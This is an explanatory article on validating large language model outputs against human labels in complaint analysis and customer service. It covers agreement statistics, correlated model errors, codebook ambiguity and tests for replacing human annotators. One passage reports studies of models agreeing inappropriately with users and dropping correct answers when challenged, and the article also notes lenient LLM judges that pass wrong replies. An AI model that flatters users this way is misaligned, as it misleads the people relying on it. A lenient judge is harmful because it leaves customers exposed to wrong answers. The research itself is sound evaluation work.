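# Human review and validation of large language model outputs in analysis and customer service

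## What is being checked, and against what?

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on large amounts of text and produce text themselves, such as a summary, a score, a category or a reply to a customer. Organisations use them to analyse text in bulk and to deal with the public directly. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes firms using them to summarise reviews and chat logs, score open-ended feedback and monitor service quality. The firms use the results to help decide what to stock and how to staff service teams. LLMs make mistakes at all of these tasks, so people check their output. How people should check it depends on what the output is for and what they compare it with.

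### Two settings

A firm that wants to know what 10,000 complaints are about might have a model assign each one a topic, then report the totals to its managers. Nobody would act on any single complaint because of its topic. If the model filed one billing complaint under refunds and one refund complaint under billing, the totals would not change.

Suppose a customer asks the same firm's chat assistant whether she can still return a coat after 40 days. The policy allows 30, but the model says yes. She posts the coat and gets no refund, and the firm may be legally liable for the reply. Correct replies to other customers do not make up for her loss. Retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies the model with the firm's approved documents when it answers, makes such mistakes rarer. Some still occur, as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body of UK regulators, concluded from one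 member's use of the technique on its own forms.

The first setting has a well-documented counterpart in government. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a system in which several LLMs vote on which themes each public response mentions. The system has processed about 200,000 responses. The department reports the share of responses that mention a theme as an estimate, and its internal guidance recommends "a dominant view was" over an exact percentage. The department knowingly accepts some error in single labels and focuses staff time on the list of themes instead, which makes sense because the models cannot assign a theme that is missing from the list.

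A tool tuned for one setting can be wrong for the other. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. People mind losing an important email more than seeing some spam, so designers tune filters to let doubtful messages through. This is sensible for sorting each message, but it makes the spam folder a biased measure of how much spam arrives. Likewise, a complaints model tuned never to miss a safety problem will overcount safety problems. Labels made for analysis can also end up being used in customer service. Once a firm uses its topic labels to decide which complaints reach the fraud team, a customer whose complaint is misfiled doesn't get a call back.

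### Where people can step in

People can check at four points, and the two settings use them differently.

Before launch, staff test the model on cases whose answers they already know, and these tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as writing text. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), lists tests of overall task execution, policy compliance and accurate tool use, across varied data sets.

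Approval before release means that a person reads an output before it is sent out or used. SecurityBrief UK reports that The Ombuds Group, a British provider of consumer dispute resolution, has adopted software under which a named handler reviews and signs off any output the system generates. Reviewing 10,000 topic labels this way would take roughly as much work as labelling them by hand. Reserving approval for the most important steps takes less work. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), refers to "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required".

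Sampling afterwards suits the complaints well, because the firm can still correct its totals. In the refund case, the firm finds the mistake after the customer has acted on it, so sampling helps only later customers. Methods for this stage are unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and its report recorded repeated calls for more guidance (NIST, 2026). The open questions in NIST's announcement of the report include how often to monitor and how to combine automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate.

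In a takeover, which is possible only in live conversation, a human worker steps in or the model hands the customer over. This transfer is called escalation, and it is the only point at which a person can still change the outcome for a customer whose conversation has started to go wrong.

### Labels and reference labels

A label is the category or score that a person or model assigns to an item, such as a complaint or a chat. A codebook is a set of written rules for choosing an item's label. In *Using Codebooks to Detect Cybercrime Topics in Text Narratives*, Chai, Sun and Staddon (2026) wrote two codebooks for complaints that consumers sent to a US financial regulator. The codebook for impostor scams includes scammers who pose as a bank or the police, and excludes romance scams that gain trust in other ways.

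Small differences in such rules change what counts as an error. Chai and colleagues' codebook for identity theft follows federal law and includes opening a new credit card in the victim's name, but not making purchases on a card the victim already had. Public guidance from the Federal Trade Commission is broader and includes both, so a model that labels a purchase on a stolen card as identity theft is wrong under the codebook but right under the guidance. Chai and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity explains why five models did poorly on the topic without the codebook. On average, 60% of the complaints they flagged were correct, compared with 83% when the prompt included the codebook.

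A reference label is the label that an organisation treats as correct for a given purpose. People usually set it, and it may be wrong, so its other names, "gold-standard label" and "ground truth", overstate its reliability. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to have domain experts set these labels where possible, and to keep the labelled items strictly separate from the examples in the prompt and any training data. Otherwise the model has already seen some of the answers, which inflates its agreement with the reference labels.

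When labels conflict or are in doubt, an expert or a panel makes a further decision, called adjudication. Chai and colleagues each labelled the same 100 complaints, met to resolve their differences and rewrote the codebook before dividing up the rest. Even so, a later review changed 38 of the 1,357 labels in their impostor-scam set.

The result also depends on whether the people who set the reference labels saw the model's answer first. When the Department for Transport compared its tool with labels that people had assigned independently, the tool scored 0.75 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false themes. When staff started from the tool's labels and changed those they disagreed with, it scored 0.93. The two comparisons used different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but labels edited from the tool's own output are an easier test than labels assigned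 independently.

An audit sample is a set of items that an organisation draws at random, with known probability, for people to check, so that it can measure or correct the model's errors. Because the probability is known, a firm can check 300 complaints and draw conclusions about all 10,000. It cannot do this with complaints that staff happened to query, however many there are.

### The two-by-two table

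Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 complaints are about refunds, according to the reference labels. The model's labels then fall into four cells.

| | Reference label: refund | Reference label: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model label: refund** | 980 (true positives) | 270 (false positives) | 1,250 |
| **Model label: other** | 20 (false negatives) | 8,730 (true negatives) | 8,750 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

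Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 980 of 1,000, or 98%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 8,730 of 9,000, or 97%. Both rates come from *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023), where the items are rooftops with and without solar panels. The model labels 97.1% of all complaints correctly, but its total for refunds is 25% too high. Because there are nine times as many complaints on other topics, the model wrongly flags 270 of them while missing only 20 refund complaints. A confidence interval that the firm computed by resampling the model's own labels would not reveal the excess.

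The accuracy of individual labels doesn't determine the accuracy of totals. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) contains a toy example in which a model is right about only 77% of items but still reports the correct number of positives, 1,000, because it makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Hopkins and King (2010) had already warned in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that a method that labels a high share of items correctly can give badly biased totals. Jerzak and colleagues give the extreme example of the rule "war never occurs", which is correct for over 99% of pairs of countries in a given year but useless for counting wars.

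So the complaints setting tolerates single errors only if they cancel, and a little algebra gives the condition. Write θ for the true share of refund complaints. The share that the model flags is, on average,

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect model's expected share equals the true share, θ, at only one value, which is (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of (1 − specificity) and (1 − sensitivity). With the rates in the table, that is 0.03 / 0.05, or 60%. The model overcounts refunds when they make up less than 60% of complaints and undercounts them when they make up more. A total that was right last quarter can therefore be wrong after a product recall changes the share of refund complaints, even if the model is the same.

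The same table applies to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or checks another model's output. A firm might use one to accept or reject refund replies. Lee and colleagues treat a correct reply as the positive case, so sensitivity is the share of correct replies the judge accepts and specificity is the share of wrong replies it rejects. Treating wrong replies as the positive case would swap the two names. If 95 of 100 replies are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the five wrong replies, which could harm a customer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that when most outputs are right, a lenient judge looks accurate while barely telling right from wrong.

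### Why raw agreement misleads

Lenient judges are one example of a wider problem, which is that high agreement can arise largely by chance. It also affects comparisons between two people, or between a person and a model, when neither is the reference. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 texts as positive, and 5 of those texts are the same. They agree on 90 texts, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. If each had marked 10 texts at random, they would still agree on 82% on average, because both would mark a given text with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

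Cohen's kappa, the commonest agreement coefficient for two raters, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieve:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, even when some labels are missing. It is one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed within items to the disagreement expected by chance from the overall mix of labels. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

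Percentage agreement and kappa differ widely in practice. On nearly 8,600 responses, the Department for Transport found that its tool and human raters agreed on 92% of theme labels, with a kappa of 0.56. The human raters also agreed with one another on 92%, with a kappa of 0.52. Most themes are absent from most responses, so raters can often agree just by marking a theme absent. When the department gave presence and absence equal weight, agreement between the tool and people fell to 72%. Verbal labels for kappa are conventions and help little in judging these results, since 0.56 is "moderate" on one scale the department quotes, while "moderate" starts at 0.60 on a stricter one.

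When positives are rare, a few labels can change a chance-corrected coefficient substantially. If the two raters above had agreed on 6 positive texts instead of 5, kappa would have been 0.56. Small samples make this worse. Chai and colleagues tested their revised impostor-scam codebook on ten complaints and reported kappas of 0.80, 1.00 and 0.80 between pairs of raters. With ten items, a kappa of 0.80 means a single disagreement. It is safest to report raw agreement, the coefficient and the number of positives together.

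### Why people became the yardstick

Until recently, software that sorted text relied on word lists or statistical models of word counts, and nobody thought it read the way people do. Researchers therefore checked it against labels assigned by people and counted every difference as the software's error, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) recount in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. This practice has continued with LLMs. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, found 27 papers in leading journals that used LLMs to measure social concepts. Of these, 22 compared the model's output with an accepted measurement, most often human labels, usually using percent agreement or a correlation. Several did not report how well the human raters agreed with one another.

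Nakamura and colleagues dispute the presumption that human labels are correct. A comparison with human labels shows whether a model reproduces those labels. When it doesn't, the model or the person may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both readings, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. Careful people often disagree on the same texts. Many who work with human labels grant this but still use them as the standard. Ye and colleagues, for example, call human input the ground truth and, in the same passage, describe it as noisy enough that a firm should average several labels per task.

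The dispute matters more for some questions than for others. Anyone can look up whether the returns policy allows 40 days, so the reference label can come from the policy itself. A complaint about a late refund could go under "refunds" or "delays", and neither label is correct until somebody writes a rule for choosing between them.

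## How are disagreements between a model and people found, and what do they show?

A member of staff might file a complaint about a late refund under "refunds" while the model files it under "delays". The firm can see this disagreement only if both label the complaint, and most complaints receive only the model's label. Firms therefore have to look for disagreements, either by comparing labels directly or by checking the models' output for signs of uncertainty. The second method costs less and can cover every item. Neither method reveals a mistake that all the models and all the people make.

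### Separate labels for the same items

The most direct method is for people and the model to label the same items under the same codebook, without seeing each other's answers. A person who has seen the model's label may simply accept it, and models tend to agree with their users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that tempted them to agree with the user. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) challenged the answers of a different set of 14 models. GPT-5.2 abandoned 0.8% of its answers, while a small DeepSeek model abandoned 40%. Telling a model that a reviewer disagrees and asking it to think again therefore partly measures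 how readily it changes its answer when challenged.

The comparison needs at least two people, because with only one, nobody can tell whether the model differs from a person more than people differ from one another. Nakamura and colleagues designed their study to address this. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning or fiscal policy, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random for each concept. Thirteen models and three people then applied the same codebook to all the texts, and the three people did not discuss any of them. Separately, 165 paid online crowd workers each labelled 20 texts for one of the concepts.

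On the seven tasks where people agreed more with each other (alpha above 0.4), human agreement averaged 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an agreement with people between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people was between 0.29 and 0.44. On 11 of the 14 tasks, crowd workers agreed less with the three coders than the models did.

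Having a person and a model label the same items separately shows where they disagree, but when both make the same mistake, it counts as a success. This method also takes human time for each item, so it usually covers only a small sample.

### Comparison by category and group

A model can score well overall and still handle one category badly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, compared several models' labels with human labels on tweets by US politicians. The best LLM missed 16% of the civil tweets and 47% of the uncivil ones. The fourth-best LLM missed fewer uncivil tweets but more civil ones, so the two would produce different estimates of incivility in the same tweets.

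A firm can make the same comparison by region, product or customer group. If the model misses more refund complaints from one region than from others, its counts will misstate how the regions differ, even if the overall total is right.

This method is less reliable for small categories. With only ten refund complaints, changing one label changes the miss rate by ten percentage points. The method also cannot reveal a problem in a group that nobody thought to check separately.

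### Disagreement among several models

A firm can run several models on every item and see where they split, without any human labels. For a yes-or-no label, Nakamura and colleagues measure this cross-model disagreement with Gini impurity:

Gini = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of models that answer yes. This is the chance that two answers, drawn at random with replacement from the models' answers, differ. If one of 13 models says that a complaint is about a refund, p is 1/13 and the Gini value is 0.14. If seven say so, the value is 0.497, close to the maximum of 0.5.

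The measure identifies texts that people find hard. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts where the three coders agreed and 0.250 for texts where they split. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five experts for two of the tasks and gave them the ten texts per task that the models disputed least and the ten they disputed most. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the least disputed texts and 60% on the most disputed.

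However, agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. On those least disputed texts, the models agreed with one another 98.6% of the time but with the experts only 89.5%. That comparison rests on 20 texts, but larger studies support the same conclusion. In Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's test, when at least one of two LLMs mislabelled a tweet, both did so 52% of the time on average. If their errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 13%. The five best LLM set-ups in that test all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, a tenth of the total.

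Different models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors.

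Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of items that two models both get wrong:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They apply it to false claims that models accept as true, but it works equally well for missed complaints. Suppose that two models each miss 10% of 1,000 refund complaints. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss 10 complaints. With a correlation of 0.3, both miss 37, so comparing the two models exposes only 63 of the 100 that each one misses. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce the 37 to 28. Halving one model's miss rate instead would reduce it to about 25.

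This helps explain why choosing models from different developers does little to prevent shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activity and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A different kind of model may help more. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also trained RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on human labels for the same task. It correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets that every LLM had mislabelled.

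Contradictions can also reveal shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both sentences, they share an error, whichever sentence is true. In their illustration, two models both accept the false sentence in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because without labels these answers look the same as correct ones.

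### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and confidence

Many firms use only one model, but they can run it several times on the same item, or reword the prompt, and see whether the label changes. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times on each text, with a setting that makes the output more random. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the three human coders, compared with 11% of the others. Gemma 3-27B changed its label on 2% and 1%, a difference too small to be informative. Rewording the prompt worked more consistently. Across 64 versions, six of the seven models varied their labels more on the texts that divided the coders.

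Running a model several times shows where its labels vary, but it doesn't reveal errors the model makes every time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Gemma 4 three times on a political advertising task and got F1 scores of 0.513, 0.512 and 0.514, which are steady but mediocre.

A model's confidence is also unreliable by default, whether the model states it or a firm computes it from the probabilities the model gives to each label. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's standard prompt asks the model to state its confidence as high, medium or low. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) treats the probabilities as useful information that a single label leaves out. Alnasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers sounded confident, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

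Gorbett and colleagues tested whether a confidence score computed from two models' internal activity could identify which of the claims both models accepted were false. On familiar data, it ranked a false claim above a true one 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new data sets, their detection methods reached only 64% to 66%. Such a score can help staff decide what to read first, but low-scoring items still need some checking.

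If every model and every person makes the same mistake, all of these signals look normal. The firm can find it only with evidence from outside the labels, such as a payment record showing whether a refund was late.

### Three explanations of a conflict

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. The firm can change the model or its prompt if the model is wrong, correct the reference label if the person is wrong, or rewrite the rule if the text and the codebook allow both readings.

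People make clear mistakes even in labels that others rely on heavily. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera cite a 2021 audit that found errors in at least 3.3% of labels, on average, across ten widely used test sets, enough to change which models scored best. But faulty reference labels do not account for every apparent model error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates and tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

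Sometimes a model and a person disagree and neither has made a mistake. One of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks was to decide whether speeches at the United Nations present climate change as a security issue. A speech that calls it a threat to humanity's survival but never mentions conflict or security could reasonably get either label. In another task, coders labelled parliamentary speeches for emotive language and had to decide whether routine thanks and praise counted.

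The pattern of agreement cannot show whether the LLMs or the codebook are at fault. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show why with a data set on threats. All five LLM set-ups mislabelled 40% of the texts in the "yes" category, but RoBERTa labelled more than half of those correctly. In the "unclear" category, RoBERTa correctly labelled only one of the 44 texts that the LLMs had all mislabelled. The LLMs may be poor at recognising "yes" texts, while the codebook defines "unclear" badly. Or the codebook may be at fault in both categories, because RoBERTa learned from the coders' own labels and may have picked up habits that the coders never wrote down.

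For each conflict, an adjudicator can ask which label the codebook supports and whether someone could reasonably defend the other one. Nakamura and colleagues did this for 200 of the climate speeches. Each of the three authors recorded a label and noted whether the codebook left room for another, and then one of them reviewed the doubtful cases. They judged 24 speeches to be ambiguous.

They also tested whether models and people disagree more on texts that people disagree about among themselves. They set aside one coder and called a text clear if the other two agreed and contested if they did not. They then compared the models with the coder they had set aside. Average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on contested ones in the more reliable tasks, and from 0.81 to 0.65 in the less reliable tasks. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity and not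 from errors peculiar to models.

That is a fair reading, but the 0.66 figure also means that some contested texts are not evenly balanced. With three coders and two possible labels, the coder set aside on a contested text always belongs to the majority of two. The models therefore sided with the majority about two times in three, compared with about half the time if both readings had always been equally good. In some of the splits, the coder in the minority probably made a mistake or gave a strained reading.

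### Why equal agreement is not equal accuracy

Nakamura and colleagues go further and argue that there is little empirical reason to prefer careful human coding on quality alone. Their human benchmark may be low, though. The three coders were the authors, PhD students in political science, who had no training, trial round or discussion of hard cases. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. On emotive language, they agreed on only 53% of texts, with an alpha of −0.02, which is no better than chance, so matching their labels there is not evidence that a model can do the task.

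However, the researchers were not solely responsible for the low benchmark. They repeated the comparison with detailed codebooks from earlier studies. One codebook asked whether sentences in party manifestos express nostalgia, and the original coders had an alpha of 0.56 with one another. Against those coders, GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 and Gemma 3-27B scored 0.57.

Better coders would not remove a more basic problem, which is that a model can agree with people more often by sharing their mistakes than by being correct. Suppose two people misread the same 10 of 100 complaints in the same way, and each mislabels a different 5 of the rest. They agree with each other on 90. A model that labels all 100 correctly agrees with each person on only 85. A model that repeats the shared misreading and mislabels 5 complaints that both people labeled correctly agrees with each person on 90, so it looks as good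 as a person and better than the model with no errors.

An LLM judge can also make real errors even when it agrees with an expert about as well as two experts agree with each other. Alnasser and colleagues used an LLM judge to label whether a model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim after being challenged. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two experts. But the judge matched the two experts only 45% of the time when they had chosen the same label. Most of its errors were matters of degree, since it matched the experts 85% of the time when the team merged the four labels into "kept" and "dropped".

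The 14 tasks are good evidence that a firm should not count every disagreement as the model's error, but they do not show that human and model labels are interchangeable, especially when the model's errors fall mainly on one category or group.

### Rewriting the codebook

If ambiguity causes many of the conflicts, clearer rules should reduce them. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a task about Cold War advice to US presidents, in which coders decided whether a passage was mainly about an adversary's politics or its military. They wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, worked examples and guidance on mixed passages. Agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models' agreement with them reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Not every model improved, and two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

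The coders' improvement may partly reflect familiarity, since they relabelled texts they had already seen and one of them had written the new rules. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or new codebook. Their Gini value was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the three coders was also higher with the new codebook, at 66% compared with 60%, but with only 22 workers that difference could be due to chance.

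At a firm, staff would first label a small random sample of complaints by hand, discuss the conflicts and rewrite the rules behind them. They would then run several models on more complaints, read those the models label differently, and keep revising the rules until clearer wording stops helping. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because its disagreement may only show that it is weak. The random sample is still necessary because staff who read only contested complaints would miss any mistake that all the models share.

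Higher agreement is not always an improvement. A rule that sends every doubtful complaint to "other" would make the labels more consistent, but the refund total would be too low.

### Bounds for items with no single right label

Some items stay ambiguous under any workable codebook, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the total as a range. The lower bound counts every ambiguous item as a no, and the upper bound counts every one as a yes. If 900 of 10,000 complaints are clearly about refunds and another 600 are ambiguous, the share of refund complaints is between 9% and 15%.

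The method uses cross-model disagreement as a first guess at which complaints are ambiguous, then corrects it with a random sample, because nobody can read all 10,000. Suppose 800 complaints are marked as ambiguous because the models disagree on them, and staff check a random 500 of the 10,000, or one in 20. They find 10 ambiguous complaints that were not marked and 4 marked complaints that are clear. The net difference of 6 corresponds to 120 in the full set, so the estimated number of ambiguous complaints rises to 920, and the range widens from 8 to 9.2 percentage points.

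The simple form of the method assumes that the labels on unambiguous items are correct. An extended version also uses the random sample to correct errors in those labels. When ambiguity is common, both versions give a range too wide to be useful. Nakamura and colleagues applied the extended version to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue. Standard methods gave much narrower ranges because they assume that every speech has one right label. Other defensible labels for the ambiguous speeches could have reversed the direction of a result.

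### An audit of public comments

Several answers may be reasonable when a model identifies themes rather than assigning yes-or-no labels. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. Four models first recorded whether each comment supported or opposed the rule and described its main argument in their own words, using five versions of the prompt. The models then repeated the task ten times with a fixed list of 17 categories that experts had developed.

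For each comment, the researchers took the theme that each model chose most often and sorted the four results by type of disagreement.

| Type of disagreement | Themes in the models' own words | Expert list |
|---|---|---|
| All four models choose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models disagree on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

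A standard accuracy test would not have shown most of this. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled, every model identified support or opposition correctly at least 92% of the time with the open prompts. Mistral Medium did best, averaging 95.6%, but with the expert list it chose the right theme for only 41% of comments, the lowest of the four models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right theme for 70%.

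Najera and colleagues argue that the expert list suppressed disagreement without resolving it. The figures are consistent with that, but some of the increase in agreement is automatic, because models that choose from 17 categories will agree more often than models that invent over a hundred. A firm that needs totals has to use a fixed list anyway. Even with the list, the models split on over 60% of comments, and the firm can use those splits to decide where people should read the original text.

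In the last step of the audit, a person and the four models separately labelled 40 comments, chosen to cover all four types of disagreement. Each then saw labels from the others and could revise their own. The person changed 21 labels, 12 to ideas the models had already raised and 9 to new ones. One comment in support of the rule came from a trainee dietitian. The person first labelled it as about the health of less affluent people, then broadened the label after seeing a passage a model had quoted.

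This shows that a reader can get ideas from the models' labels, but not that the revised labels were better, because Najera and colleagues did not measure the quality of anyone's revisions. Llama 3.3 also produced new ideas in 12 of the 40 comments. The study had only one human reader, so it is unclear whether what this person added is typical of people in general.

### The majority label and the spread of opinion

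If six of ten readers think a customer's message sounds annoyed and four think it sounds neutral, the majority label is "annoyed". A model that gives this answer every time scores perfectly against the majority label, but its output doesn't reflect the four readers who disagreed. Researchers call such differences human label variation. Some methods treat each person's label as a noisy measurement of one true answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) instead treats the distribution of human labels as the target.

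Checking whether a model matches the distribution of people's answers requires different tests. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses two. The first measures whether the model is more uncertain about items on which people disagree more, and the second measures the gap between the model's predicted split and the actual one. A model can pass the first and fail the second, for example by identifying the items people disagree about but predicting a 90–10 split where people divide 60–40.

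In the evidence so far, models reproduce the spread of human labels much less well than the majority label. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labelled with one or more of 28 categories. They asked four models for 40 answers per comment and compared the spread of those answers with that of the human labels. The correlation between human and model uncertainty was only 0.20 to 0.24, while it was 0.47 for a version of RoBERTa trained on human labels from the same collection.

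The models agreed with people fairly well on gratitude, which writers usually express in obvious words, and poorly on approval, which readers often have to infer. Statistical adjustment narrowed the overall gap between the human and model distributions by up to 14%, but the trained RoBERTa still came much closer to the human distributions. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires training on the task, not a larger model, but their evidence on size is weak because all four models were small or low-cost.

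These results are consistent with the finding that cross-model disagreement rises on texts that divide people. Disagreement among several different models can help identify the items on which people are likely to split, while variation in one model's repeated answers is a weaker guide. Neither method measures the size of the split. A firm that wants to know what share of its customers would find a reply rude needs to ask a number of people.

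## How does an organisation decide whether to trust the model or the person?

A firm with 10,000 complaints must decide separately whether a model may label them in place of staff, and whose label stands when the model and a member of staff disagree about a complaint. The first decision depends on how well the model and staff each perform across the whole task. The second depends on what the two labels together imply about that complaint, and on how serious a mistake would be. Even a model good enough to replace staff will be wrong in some of these disagreements, and a weaker one may still flag problems worth following up.

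### Comparing the model with one person at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares a model with individual people. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, and the test checks whether the model represents the group about as well as its individual members do. Individual people sometimes disagree with the majority label, so knowing that a model matches it on 75% of items is not enough to decide whether to trust the model or a person.

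Suppose Asha, three colleagues and the model each label the same 100 complaints. The firm first leaves Asha out. For each complaint, it works out what share of the other three people chose Asha's label and what share chose the model's. Whichever has the higher share is closer to the group, and equal shares are a tie. (For numerical scores, it measures the distance from the others' scores instead.) Suppose the two tie on 70 complaints, the model is closer on 18 and Asha is closer on 12. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well as Asha on 88% of complaints, and she does at least as well as the model on 82%.

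Asha's labels cost more than the model's, so the firm subtracts an allowance, ε, from her 82%. A paired t-test then checks whether the model's 88% exceeds the remainder by more than chance would explain:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n).

Here d̄ is Asha's percentage minus the model's, n is the number of complaints, and s is the standard deviation of the differences across complaints. With an allowance of 0.1, t is (−0.06 − 0.1) / 0.055, or about −2.9, which is strong enough evidence that the model beats Asha. Without the allowance, t would be −1.1 and the result would be inconclusive.

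The firm then repeats the comparison for each colleague. Running four tests increases the chance of a false win, so the firm applies a standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which requires stronger evidence for each win. The model's winning rate is the share of people it beats. Calderon and colleagues consider the replacement justified if this rate is at least 0.5, though they suggest a stricter threshold for high-stakes work. To choose between models, they prefer the average of everyone's figures, such as Asha's 88%, because the winning rate ignores the size of each win.

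The allowance greatly affects the result. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. If Asha had been closer on 18 complaints and the model on 12, the model would have trailed her by six percentage points, yet with an allowance of 0.2 it could still have beaten her under the test. A pass therefore means the model is not much worse than the people, given its price. The test is most lenient when the people are experts, so a firm whose errors are expensive has good reason to choose a smaller allowance.

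A smaller allowance requires more labels. With an allowance of 0.2, the best model for each data set usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items, and with fewer than 50 in half the data sets. An allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150 items.

### Results from 2024 models and later uses

The original results are now mostly of historical interest, because the six models tested date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. At least one model passed on nine of the ten data sets with some form of prompt. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt helped nearly every model, while asking for step-by-step reasoning often made results worse.

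The results also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. When labelling how two associated words are related, GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of items, but the crowd workers agreed with one another only 33% of the time, and the model passed by beating half of them. When comparing pairs of chatbot conversations, it matched the majority on 68% of items but beat none of the three experts, who agreed with one another 66% of the time. Overall results also hid differences within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed for colour features but struggled with shape, so a firm needs to test each kind of label separately.

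Later studies have exposed practical problems with the test. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) used it with 288 people who each rated only ten pairs of texts, too few to show whether a model beats any one person, so the winning rate was uninformative. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes the original test's three authors, offers a version that works without a record of who gave each label. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If staff have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall to 0.56 at the lowest. The procedure repeats this on many random resamples, and the model passes only if the result holds in about 95% of them.

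Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model and data set pairings (35%). When the researchers chose the best prompt for each pairing, 47% passed. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports a wider gap in the scoring of students' answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed the original test on 90 of 103 marking criteria, but only 42% of all the combinations passed.

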